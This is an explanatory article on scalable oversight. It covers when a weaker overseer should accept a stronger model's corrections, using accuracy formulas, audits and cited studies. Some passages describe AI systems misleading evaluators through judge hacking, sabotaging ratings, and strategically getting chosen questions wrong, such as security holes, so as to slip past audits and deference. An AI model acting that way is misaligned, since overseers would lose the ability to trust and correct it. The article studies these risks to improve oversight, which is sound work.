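# When a Weaker Overseer Should Accept a Stronger Model's Corrections

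## What it means for a stronger model to correct its overseer

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Handling corrections is one part of this problem. An overseer, which may be a person or a small language model, judges a piece of work. A more capable adviser disputes the judgment, with or without reasons, and the overseer either changes its answer or keeps it. Somebody will then act on the overseer's final answer or use it to train another system. The practical question is when accepting the correction makes that answer more likely to be right.

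For example, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked paid raters to judge whether single sentences from the answers of Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. They had also built an AI fact-checker that was more accurate overall than a typical rater. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, explains how they bear on each claim and gives a verdict. In one sample output, about strawberries as a source of vitamin C, it cites an adult's daily need of 40 milligrams and a US Department of Agriculture figure of 58.8 milligrams per 100 grams of raw strawberries, and gives the verdict "accurate".

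Now suppose the verdict had gone the other way. A rater marks the strawberry sentence accurate, and the checker returns "inaccurate" on the grounds that adults need 40 milligrams a day and fresh strawberries can contain as little as 5 milligrams per 100 grams, so a 100-gram helping covers an eighth of the daily need, which is not a significant portion. Both figures are real, but the 5 milligrams is the bottom of a range of 5 to 50 in another source that the checker quoted in the same sample. Leaving out the rest of the range makes it easy to reach the wrong verdict. A rater who knows nothing about fruit sees a short argument with a citation, from a system that is usually better at this than they are.

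The rater should switch if the sentence is false, but cannot simply look that up on the screen. If the sentence is false, switching is a good flip, a change from a wrong first judgment to a right final one, and holding firm is a wrong refusal. If the sentence is true, switching is a bad flip and holding firm is a right refusal. The strawberry sentence is true according to the Department of Agriculture figure, so a rater who gave in to the argument above would have made a bad flip.

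von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, list the same four outcomes under names that they take from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues:

| First judgment | Correction | Final judgment | Outcome | Name in research on reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | good flip | correct AI reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | wrong refusal | incorrect self-reliance |
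| right | wrong | wrong | bad flip | over-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | right refusal | correct self-reliance |

The table covers only disagreements. When adviser and overseer give the same answer, there is no correction to accept, and von Felten and colleagues leave such cases out because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice or would have said the same anyway. The table also assumes that one of the two parties is right, which is safe when the only labels are "accurate" and "inaccurate" but can fail when there are more options. In von Felten and colleagues' task, people chose between a cold, influenza and dengue fever. If the patient had dengue, a participant who picked a cold could be advised to pick influenza. The adviser would be right that the first judgment was wrong, but a participant who followed the advice would still be wrong.

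### Relying too much and too little

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice that the overseer would have done better without. Under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Raees and Papangelis's (2026) review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found that researchers count these in different ways. An older convention uses only the advice and the final decision. Under that convention, a person who starts out wrong, hears the same wrong answer from a model and stays wrong has over-relied, even though the advice changed nothing. Schemmer and colleagues' convention also uses the person's first judgment, so it requires a two-step design in which people answer alone, then see the advice and may revise their answer. Most of the studies in the review now use this design.

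In Jain and colleagues' study, raters saw the checker's output above the sentence from the start, so there was no first judgment to compare with the final one. The researchers measured over-reliance by testing whether raters with the checker did worse than a separate unaided group on the sentences the checker got wrong. This comparison can show harm on average, but not which raters changed their judgments. Jain and colleagues also note that they sorted cases by the checker's final verdict, and a wrong verdict can come with sound quotations that help a careful reader.

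When an overseer's first judgment is recorded, two rates describe how it handles corrections: the share of right corrections it accepts when it started out wrong, and the share of wrong corrections it refuses when it started out right. Both are needed because an overseer that accepts every correction (blanket deference) scores 100 percent on the first and zero on the second, while one that refuses every correction scores the reverse.

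The important measure is the overseer's discernment, the gap between how often it accepts right corrections and how often it accepts wrong ones. An overseer that accepts 80 of 100 right corrections and 80 of 100 wrong ones has not told them apart. If it accepts only 30 of the wrong ones, it has, but whether its final accuracy rises also depends on how often the corrections are right.

### Why the judgment matters in training

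One rater's verdict on strawberries does little harm by itself, but developers train models on large numbers of such verdicts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers and say which they prefer. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those preferences so that it can score new answers without a person. They then train the original model to produce answers that score well.

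An error that raters make consistently therefore spreads to answers no rater saw. Shah and colleagues give the example of reward models tending to favour longer answers. This may be because raters like informative answers, which happen to be long, or because tired raters fall back on length when they cannot assess the content.

Some tasks need no rater. For example, a program can run code against tests, and developers can use the result directly as the reward. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points to creative writing and the design of scientific experiments as areas that programs check poorly, where training still relies on human experts or on ratings from other models. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) says that if developers keep using human feedback for large language models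 (LLMs), it has to stay accurate as the models reach and pass expert level. In Jain and colleagues' task, the typical rater was already less accurate than the checker.

Training pushes a model toward whatever raters approve of, and their approval stops being a reliable sign of accuracy once they can no longer tell good work from work that only looks good. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, warned that a model might learn answers that please the evaluator but are systematically flawed in ways that exploit human biases. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) later documented models that learned to persuade evaluators even when wrong. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because persuasive wrong answers earn reward and training makes rewarded answers more common. Researchers now call exploiting an overseer's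 biases judge hacking.

Elasky and colleagues observe that endorsing a wrong answer does more damage than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. If the checker disputes a true sentence and the rater gives in, a good answer goes unrewarded, but if the rater had rejected a false sentence and gives in when the checker defends it, training rewards a falsehood. For an overseer in a training pipeline, accepting a correction in an answer's favor is therefore riskier than accepting one against it, particularly when the adviser wrote the answer.

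Jain and colleagues argue for keeping the overseer even when the adviser is more accurate on average, because the adviser can still do unexpectedly badly on particular problems, and a capable model might one day sabotage the ratings it gives. An overseer that always deferred would make the final judgments as accurate as the adviser's, but it would catch neither the errors nor the sabotage.

The same decision comes up after training. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the overseer of a model in everyday use is often one person deciding whether to accept one answer.

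### How researchers test it

To study corrections, researchers have to establish who was right. They therefore choose questions that the overseer finds hard but whose answers they already know, and they score both the overseer and the adviser against those answers, called the reference standard. The idea goes back to sandwiching, which Cotra proposed in 2021. In sandwiching, the model is more capable than the non-experts but less capable than the experts, and the non-experts try to reach expert-level answers with its help. In practice, researchers often use a fixed list of correct answers in place of the experts.

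Studies take their standards of correctness from different sources. In the study by Jain and colleagues, three people specially trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence, and the majority label counted as correct. The overseers came from an online platform and were not selected for fact-checking skill. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) used comprehension questions about science-fiction stories that the advisers could read but the overseer could not.

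Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technical developments that few people know well. The statements in one pair differ on whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restrained an existing market or only funded exploratory research. Elasky and colleagues used programming problems with test cases, and used smaller models as overseers because they are cheaper than people and allow far more trials.

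All of these are substitutes for the situation that worries people, in which the adviser is more capable than the overseer in every respect. Shah and colleagues point out that hiding a story from the overseer leaves its reasoning intact, whereas a future overseer may also be worse at reasoning and at resisting persuasion. Using a small model as the overseer does create a gap in reasoning, they note, but the gap may be so large that the small model cannot follow the arguments at all. Jain and colleagues add that trustworthy reference standards will become harder to collect as models surpass the experts.

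Experimenters must also decide what the adviser may argue. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for an answer that the experimenter assigns, and the overseer can usually ask it questions before deciding. Experimenters often assign the wrong answer half the time. In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to argue for. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two advisers argue for opposing answers in front of the overseer.

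Roger introduced the term "open consultancy" in *Open consultancy* (2024) for a scheme that also trains the adviser to be as convincing as possible, and remarked that ordinary RLHF comes close to it. Kenton and colleagues use the term more loosely, whether or not the adviser is trained this way. The strawberry case is closest to open consultancy in this looser sense, since the checker reaches its own verdict and then supports it.

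Experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time so that overseers who always accept its advice do no better than chance. Nobody would seek out a consultant with that record, but one researcher who had run such experiments explained the choice in a comment on Roger's post. If the consultant were right 90 percent of the time, overseers could score 90 percent by accepting everything, and the experiment would reveal little about the method of supervision.

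The design sacrifices realism. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, object that it leaves out the danger that overseers who know a system is usually right will rely on it too much. They chose instead to tell people that their model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

### Judging the help

An overseer needs help when it cannot judge a matter well, and it may misjudge the help for the same reason. Recchia and colleagues call a broader version of this problem a "dependency trap". People most want AI where expert judgment is scarce or unreliable, but they need human judgment to be confident that the AI is reliable. Recchia and colleagues also expect undue deference to become more likely when overseers believe the system knows more than they do, and that belief is usually correct when the adviser is more capable.

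The usual hope is that a correction is easier to judge than the original work. This is a key assumption of Saunders and colleagues' proposal to give evaluators written critiques, which explain the reasons for a correction. The assumption holds especially well in one of their practice tasks, where a model adds 505,579 and 900,050 and gets 1,505,629. The critique states that the sixth digit from the right should be a 4. An evaluator can confirm this by checking that column and the carry into it, without redoing the whole sum. Shah and colleagues imagine a legal contract of several thousand pages, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. If a second model identifies a flaw in a few lines, a person can read those lines and quickly decide whether the flaw is real.

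The rater has no such shortcut with the strawberry critique. To see what is wrong with it, the rater has to find out that 5 milligrams is the low end of a range and that another source gives a much higher figure, which is most of the fact-check they were already struggling with. Shah and colleagues accept that raters may be unable to tell whether a critique is accurate, and that a rater "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer. As a remedy, they discuss having another model criticise the critique, which leads to debate, but the overseer then has to judge that exchange too.

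Roger's case for open consultancy depends on true claims being easier to argue for than false ones. If the best argument for the right answer convinces the overseer more than the best argument for the wrong one, an adviser trained to convince will end up arguing for the right answer, whatever its other aims. A commenter on Roger's post doubted that true claims have this advantage with non-expert overseers. A model can write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert who hears only one of them may well accept it. On this view, the overseer learns something only by comparing the two arguments. Roger agreed that the interaction between arguments often matters and said experiments would have to show when, and for which tasks.

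## Theory: when accepting a correction raises accuracy

For a yes-or-no question, a little algebra connects an overseer's discernment and the reliability of the corrections to the accuracy of the final judgment.

### The accuracy formula

Let h be the overseer's accuracy before hearing any advice and a the adviser's accuracy. Let c be the share of cases where only the adviser is right, and w the share where only the overseer is right. In the remaining cases both are right or both are wrong. The overseer's accuracy h is the both-right share plus w, and the adviser's accuracy a is the both-right share plus c. Subtracting one from the other gives:

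c − w = a − h

If the adviser is 20 points more accurate, c is 20 points larger than w, however often the two disagree.

Corrections arise only in the c and w cases. Suppose the overseer accepts a share p of the right corrections and a share q of the wrong ones. Every right correction it accepts is a good flip and every wrong one is a bad flip, so:

final accuracy = h + (c × p) − (w × q)

An overseer that refuses every correction keeps its own accuracy, h. An overseer that accepts every correction has p = q = 1, so its accuracy is h + c − w, which equals the model's accuracy, a. Discernment is the difference p − q.

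Suppose an overseer is right 70 percent of the time, an adviser is right 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, meaning that the adviser is right equally often whether the overseer is right or wrong. Then c is 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27, and w is 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.07. An overseer who accepts 95 percent of the right corrections and 50 percent of the wrong ones reaches 0.70 + 0.2565 − 0.035 = 0.9215, or about 92 percent. Even though this overseer accepts half of the wrong corrections, the result is more accurate than the overseer alone or blanket deference to the adviser, which gives 90 percent.

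The adviser in this example is right in 90 percent of all cases but in only 79 percent of disputed ones (27 of every 34). Its errors are overrepresented in disputed cases because an overseer with some skill agrees with most of its right answers. The 79 percent figure is the relevant one for an overseer deciding whether to accept a correction.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use a version of this formula that assumes independent errors. They pooled more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. The AI was right and the person wrong in 21 percent of cases, and people accepted the AI's answer in 34 percent of those. The person was right and the AI wrong in 13 percent, and people kept their own answer in 80 percent of those. By the formula, the advice raised accuracy by about 4.5 percentage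 points, whereas always deferring to the AI would have raised it by 8.

Berger and colleagues propose that when a person and the AI disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer should break the tie. These tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71 percent of the disputes where it was right and 53 percent of those where it was wrong. This raised accuracy by about 8 points, the same as always accepting the AI's answer. Discernment, the gap between those two rates, rose only from 14 points to 18, so most of the improvement came from siding with the AI more often. The method also needs a competent second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. On fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right 51 percent of the time, it did worse than some forms of AI advice that came with explanations.

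### As the adviser improves

If the adviser's accuracy rises to 99 percent and the overseer is unchanged, c is 0.297 and w is 0.007. Accepting 95 percent of right corrections and 50 percent of wrong ones then gives 0.70 + 0.282 − 0.0035, or about 98 percent. Accepting every correction gives 99 percent, so the same discernment that added two points before now lowers accuracy by about one.

An overseer beats blanket deference only when the wrong corrections it refuses outnumber the right ones it refuses:

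w × (1 − q) > c × (1 − p)

With the 90 percent adviser, the overseer refuses 3.5 wrong corrections and 1.35 right ones per 100 judgments. With the 99 percent adviser, it refuses 0.35 wrong ones and 1.5 right ones. Once the adviser's accuracy passes about 96 percent, the overseer refuses more right corrections than wrong ones and would be more accurate if it accepted them all. At 99 percent, even an overseer that caught every wrong correction would have to accept more than 97.6 percent of the right ones to do better than accepting every correction.

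This is because the corrections that leave this overseer unconvinced are much more likely to be right when they come from the better adviser. With the 90 percent adviser, 28 percent of them are right, so refusing them makes sense. With the 99 percent adviser, 81 percent are right. The overseer's doubts are equally informative in both cases, but the odds that a correction is right, before anyone reads the argument for it, are about 4 to 1 with the first adviser and about 42 to 1 with the second, so ordinary doubt doesn't justify refusing the second adviser's corrections.

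An overseer that knows this can adjust how readily it accepts corrections. Berger and colleagues borrow a model from signal detection theory that treats the ability to tell right advice from wrong as separate from the general readiness to accept advice. In that model, accepting 95 percent of right corrections and 50 percent of wrong ones is very close to the best use of this overseer's ability when the adviser is right 90 percent of the time. When the adviser is right 99 percent of the time, the best use of the same ability is to accept about 99.9 percent of right corrections and 93 percent of wrong ones, for a final accuracy of 99.02 percent. The ability does no harm when the overseer uses it well, but its benefit over accepting every correction shrinks from two percentage points to 0.02.

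Even that may be optimistic, because it assumes the overseer stays as alert as before. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes do great harm, points out that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so checking can take more work as accuracy rises. It also warns that if AI triples the number of applications to a review agency and better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half.

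### More than two answers

The identity c − w = a − h also holds for questions with more than two options, but the two parties can then disagree and both be wrong. In the example with the 90 percent adviser, both are wrong 3 percent of the time. If there are four options and errors fall evenly across the wrong ones, they pick different wrong answers in two thirds of those cases. Disputes then make up 36 percent of all cases. The adviser is right in 75 percent of disputes, the overseer in 19 percent, and neither in 6 percent.

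With more than two options, agreement is better evidence, because two people who err independently seldom choose the same wrong one. When the parties agree, they are right 98 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent when there are only two options. The gain is smaller for language models, because they often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on four-option questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options.

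The formula also needs a term for cases where the overseer finds the right answer after both parties started out wrong. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, recorded such cases in trivia tournaments, where teams of experienced players guessed, saw the answers of two AI teammates and then gave a final answer. When both sides were wrong at first, the teams still found the right answer 5.5 percent of the time. In the worked example, this would add less than 0.2 points, but it would matter more on questions that both sides usually miss. An overseer can therefore treat a correction as a reason to think again without adopting the adviser's answer.

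### When one mistake costs more than the other

Accuracy counts all errors equally. Let C1 be the cost of accepting a wrong correction and C2 the cost of refusing a right one. If the chance that the correction is right is r, accepting has an expected cost of (1 − r) × C1 and refusing has an expected cost of r × C2. Accepting is cheaper when:

r > C1 / (C1 + C2)

This is a case of the general rule for classifiers in Elkan's (2001) *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. In medicine, the same rule is known as the threshold model of Pauker and Kassirer, under which doctors treat a patient once the probability of disease passes a certain point. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* writes that point as 1 / (1 + benefit/harm), where the benefit is to treated patients who have the disease and the harm is to treated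 patients who do not. If C1 is the harm and C2 is the benefit, this expression is identical to the one above.

If wrongly accepting a correction does as much damage as wrongly refusing one, the overseer should accept when the correction is more than 50 percent likely to be right. In training, however, endorsing a wrong answer does more damage than rejecting a right one. Suppose it does five times as much. If the overseer has rejected an answer and the adviser defends it, the overseer should accept the correction only if it is at least 83 percent likely to be right, because accepting wrongly would mean endorsing a wrong answer. If the overseer has approved an answer and the adviser disputes it, the threshold drops to 17 percent, because accepting wrongly would mean rejecting a right answer.

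If corrections in both directions are equally reliable, a correction from the 90 percent adviser that convinces the overseer is right 88 percent of the time, so the overseer should accept it in either direction. A correction that fails to convince is right 28 percent of the time, which is enough to justify withdrawing approval from an answer but far too low to justify granting it. With the 99 percent adviser, an unconvincing defence of an answer is right 81 percent of the time, just short of the 83 percent needed to grant approval. An overseer trying to avoid rewarding false answers therefore has reason to refuse some corrections that an overseer interested only in accuracy would accept.

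### Measuring an overseer's reliance

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) call p relative AI reliance (RAIR) and 1 − q relative self-reliance (RSR). Their condition for outperforming the AI is the inequality above in different symbols.

The researchers tried out the measures in a two-step experiment with 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. About half saw only the AI's verdict, and the rest also saw which words had influenced it. The researchers picked the reviews so that the AI was right exactly half the time.

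| Group | Right corrections accepted (RAIR) | Wrong corrections refused (RSR) | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 29.6% | 71.9% | 1.5 points |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% | 8.3 points |

In Schemmer and colleagues' study, the first group accepted 29.6 percent of right corrections and 28.1 percent of wrong ones, so they mostly rejected corrections whether or not they were right. The discernment column, calculated from the study's figures, therefore does not support Schemmer and colleagues' reading of the 71.9 percent as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. Highlighting significantly raised acceptance of right corrections and left acceptance of wrong ones about the same. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), by contrast, explanations made people follow advice more often, with no measurable difference between right and wrong advice. *Toward Human-AI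 Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that on questions where the AI had low confidence, people accepted 77 percent of right suggestions and 61 percent of wrong ones, a gap of 16 points.

Simpler measures don't capture the gap. Some researchers report only the switch fraction, which is how often people change their answer to match the advice. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that if an AI is right two thirds of the time and people follow it two thirds of the time, their accuracy could be anywhere from 33 to 100 percent, depending on which third of its answers they override.

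Researchers also disagree about what counts as appropriate reliance. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate if the final accuracy is higher than both the person's and the AI's. By that standard, the overseer in the worked example relies appropriately on the 90 percent adviser and inappropriately on the 99 percent one, despite treating both the same way. Under a more common definition, people rely appropriately if they follow the AI in the cases where it is right and not in the cases where it is wrong. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object that this definition produces contradictions. A team that does worse than its AI seems to have relied on it too little, yet studies of such teams have traced most of the loss to people accepting wrong advice, which looks like relying on it too much.

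They compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They define reliance as the share of disputes in which a person sides with the AI, and call it excessive or insufficient only if it is above or below the ideal decision-maker's share. Any remaining loss comes from siding with the AI in the wrong disputes. The overseer facing the 99 percent adviser sides with it in 94 percent of disputes, but would make the best use of its own ability by doing so in 99.7 percent. It therefore relies too little, even though it accepts half of the wrong corrections. This diagnosis is more useful because it separates relying too much or too little, which an overseer could fix by learning the adviser's track record, from siding with the AI in the wrong disputes, which takes better judgment to fix.

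### Shared errors

The analysis so far assumes that the overseer's and adviser's errors are independent, but in practice a question that misleads one may well mislead the other. Cases in which both are wrong count toward neither c nor w, so shared errors shrink c and w by the same amount and leave their difference unchanged. Blanket deference therefore still yields accuracy a. The ceiling on accuracy falls, however, because choosing between two wrong answers cannot produce a right one. In the example with the 90 percent adviser, perfect discernment would reach 97 percent if errors were independent. If the adviser erred only where the overseer also erred, there would be no wrong corrections to catch, and perfect discernment would reach 90 percent.

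Two recent studies measured how strongly language models' errors correlate when the models act as judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models pick the better of two responses. Five small open-weight models, each used with two prompts, had an average error correlation of 0.21. The correlation between frontier models and the small ones was only 0.07. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another and found an average error correlation of 0.39. Kohli scored the models against the majority view of 100 people and deliberately included sentences that people dispute, so some of these errors may be defensible minority readings.

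The table applies these correlations to the 70 percent overseer and the 90 percent adviser, with the same acceptance rates of 95 and 50 percent.

| Error correlation | Only adviser right (c) | Only overseer right (w) | Final accuracy | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 27.0% | 7.0% | 92.2% | 97.0% |
| 0.07 (frontier and small models, Hossain and colleagues) | 26.0% | 6.0% | 91.7% | 96.0% |
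| 0.21 (small models, Hossain and colleagues) | 24.1% | 4.1% | 90.9% | 94.1% |
| 0.39 (nine judges, Kohli) | 21.6% | 1.6% | 89.7% | 91.6% |

In the last row, the overseer does slightly worse than it would by always deferring. The second row is the most encouraging for scalable oversight because it covers the relevant case, a weak model overseeing a strong one, and the errors there were nearly independent.

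Shared errors also weaken the safeguard of asking a second strong model. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the judges supply about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) independent judges. By this formula, Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have all agreed on a wrong answer. Hossain and colleagues tested three frontier models from different companies, each 91 to 93 percent accurate. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as expected by chance.

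The problem of shared errors seems to grow with capability. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. A second opinion from a weaker, different model may therefore add information that another frontier model would not. But adding weaker models does not always improve a majority vote. In Hossain and colleagues' test, the three frontier models reached 93.3 percent accuracy by majority vote, while a mixed panel of eleven reached 91.5 percent.

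### An adviser that chooses where to mislead

A strategic adviser could choose which questions to get wrong, whereas an honest adviser errs only where its abilities run out. Suppose it answers 990 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the ten it deliberately gets wrong are the ones about whether a piece of code has a security hole. An overseer that always defers to it is 99 percent accurate but wrong about every security hole. Average accuracy limits the number of errors, but not how much each one matters. The adviser could also pick questions where the overseer is easy to persuade, which would push q toward 1 in those cases, whatever the overseer's average. If it could quietly do worse work on chosen topics, it wouldn't need to argue for anything false.

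Even an honest adviser's average record can mislead when the parties disagree. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider parties who each give a probability for a yes-or-no question and are calibrated, so that whatever they call 80 percent likely happens 80 percent of the time. They prove that the only fixed rules for combining these probabilities into one answer that are always at least as accurate as the worst party are those that always follow the same party, except possibly when another party is completely certain. Averaging the probabilities can be less accurate than the worst party, and so can following whoever is more confident.

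The proof relies on the fact that an adviser can be calibrated across all cases but not among the disputed ones. Say an adviser is 95 percent confident in each of 1,000 answers and right in 950. If the overseer disputes 60 of them, including all 50 errors, the adviser is right in only one dispute in six, so its stated confidence is no use in settling them. Gor and colleagues saw something similar in their trivia games. When the humans and the AI disagreed, picking the answer by the AI's reported confidence did little better than chance.

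Peng and colleagues conclude that a reliable rule needs either independent errors or data on how the parties' answers relate to each other and to the truth. Learning-to-defer methods use such data. In the usual version, which goes back to Madras and colleagues in 2018, a model learns which cases to decide itself and which to hand to a person. For example, the overseer's 70 percent average and the adviser's 90 percent could come from two equally common topics. On the first, the adviser is always right and the overseer is right half the time. On the second, the adviser is right 80 percent of the time and the overseer 90 percent. Deferring only on the first topic gives 95 percent accuracy, and the overseer doesn't have to evaluate any arguments. Jain and colleagues found a real reversal of this kind. On the sentences where their checker was least confident, raters scored 71.3 percent and the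 checker 60.5 percent.

A learned rule like this depends on the adviser still behaving as it did when the data were collected. A new version of the model may have different weaknesses, and a strategic adviser could behave well on any topic until the overseer learns to defer to it there.

### What an audit can establish

The overseer can estimate how often corrections are wrong by checking a random sample against a reference standard. Suppose it checks 300 and all are right. If the true error rate were 1 percent, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9 percent. The overseer can therefore be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 1 percent. As a rule of thumb, when no errors are found, the upper limit on the error rate at this confidence level is 3 divided by the number of checks, so a limit of 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 checks. A single error among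 the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 percent.

This test is demanding because it measures the error rate among the adviser's corrections, not among all its answers. In the worked example, about 62 of 300 corrections from the adviser with 90 percent accuracy would be wrong, compared with about seven of 300 from the adviser with 99 percent accuracy. For fewer than 1 percent of corrections to be wrong, the adviser would have to answer more than 99.5 percent of all questions correctly. At that level of accuracy, it is hard to do better than accepting every correction if all errors are equally serious.

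The guarantee covers later corrections only if they resemble the audited ones. If an adviser misleads in one correction in 1,000, an audit of 300 has a 74 percent chance of missing every misleading correction. Drawing the sample at random after the adviser has committed to its corrections at least prevents it from behaving well only when someone is checking. Rare, high-stakes topics need separate audits, each requiring another 300 checks to reach the same limit.

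Every check requires a source of true labels, and the overseer's own opinion is a poor substitute. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge model is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction of its verdicts can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half.

### Deference in epistemology

Philosophers have a similar dispute about how a layperson should treat an expert. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski argues that the belief of a genuine authority should replace the layperson's own reasons rather than be weighed alongside them. The main argument for this view, called preemptionism, is that if the authority has a better track record than you, you will do worse on average whenever you let your own reasons override the authority's belief.

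In the worked example, the track-record argument fails for the first adviser and succeeds for the second. Replacing one's view with the adviser's yields 90 percent accuracy with the first and 99 percent with the second. Weighing the correction against one's own reasons, with acceptance rates of 95 and 50 percent, yields 92 percent with the first and 98 percent with the second. Someone who weighed perfectly would never do worse than someone who defers, because they could always choose to defer fully. The case for preemption therefore depends on people weighing badly, and it gets stronger as the gap in accuracy widens.

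Jennifer Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018), argues for treating experts as advisers whose testimony counts as evidence alongside everything else a person knows. She objects to preemption partly because people who have set their own reasons aside have no way to notice that an authority has gone badly wrong. In the formula, preemption sets q to 1. This lowers accuracy by 0.7 points when the adviser is honest and 99 percent accurate, and could lower it far more when the adviser chooses where to mislead.

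Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the dispute to AI and sides with weighing. He thinks the objections to preemption are stronger for AI systems, since their reasoning is often opaque and they give fewer signs of failing, such as hesitation. He proposes deferring to a system with an established advantage unless the question lies outside the domain where people have validated the system, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. This is closer to preemption with exceptions than to weighing each case afresh. It suits the 99 percent adviser well, because it limits refusal to cases where wrong corrections are probably concentrated. The exception for a disagreeing authority is weaker than it looks, since a comparable AI that shares the adviser's errors will not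 disagree with them.

How to use a correction also depends on why the adviser is better. Ned Hall, in *Two Mistakes About Credence and Chance* (2004), distinguishes database experts, who have more information, from analyst experts, who are better at judging what the information supports. The strawberry checker is mainly a database expert for a rater who has not looked anything up. Adam Elga, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), uses the term "guru" for an adviser whose judgment one trusts completely but who may lack some of one's evidence. He recommends believing what the guru would believe if they had that evidence too.

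An overseer can often find out whether a disagreement with an AI adviser comes from missing facts or bad reasoning by supplying the evidence and asking again. Suppose the adviser is right 90 percent of the time, and in another 7 percent of cases only the overseer is right, always because the adviser lacked some facts. Supplying those facts would raise the adviser's accuracy to 97 percent, and deferring to its second answer would be more accurate than weighing its first answer against the overseer's own. If the adviser reasoned badly in those cases, asking again would not help and would give a persuasive adviser another chance to argue.

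Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) considers a novice who hears two experts disagree and cannot assess the subject directly. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the arguments the experts exchange, how many other experts agree with each, what third parties say about the experts' competence, the experts' interests and biases, and their past records. The overseer's acceptance rates of 95 and 50 percent describe how well it judges from the arguments alone. Goldman suggests that a novice can treat quick rebuttals as an indirect sign of expertise, but training that rewards persuasiveness would produce such rebuttals whether or not the adviser was right.

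Goldman points out that agreement from followers who believe whatever their leader says adds nothing to the leader's word, which is the extreme case of shared errors. The judgments of third parties correspond to an outside audit. An adviser's interests matter most when it might be acting strategically, since its past record would then be falsely reassuring. Goldman thinks novices can often check a record even in a field they do not understand, because claims that only experts can assess at first may become easy for anyone to verify later. For example, a novice who cannot calculate the date of an eclipse can still see whether it happens on the predicted day. An overseer can likewise build a record from corrections that are eventually shown to be right or wrong, provided that it logs its first judgment and the adviser's answer before then.

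## Medical second opinions and expert review by people

For decades, hospitals have kept records of cases in which a pathologist examines a biopsy or a radiologist reads a scan, and a second doctor reviews the same material. An operation sometimes reveals which doctor was right. The first doctor corresponds to the overseer and a second doctor who disagrees corresponds to the adviser, although the second doctor is more capable only if they specialise in the problem at hand. The first doctor seldom gets to accept or refuse the correction, because the hospital treating the patient often acts on its own specialist's reading. The records are therefore of little use for measuring discernment. They are more useful for estimating how often a specialist's correction is right, and so how well an overseer would do by accepting every correction.

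### How often the second reader disagrees

*Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) reviews 46 studies in which two or more radiologists read the same images. The rate of significant discrepancies ranged from 0.4 to 22 percent. Peers who checked each other's general work rarely disagreed. A randomised peer review of 11,222 examinations found that 2.7 percent of the reports should change, and neuroradiologists at a single institution differed on 2 percent of 1,000 cases. Disagreement was more common on scans of abdominal injuries. In one study of these scans, second readers disputed 30 percent of the first reports, but this changed the care of only 2.3 percent of patients.

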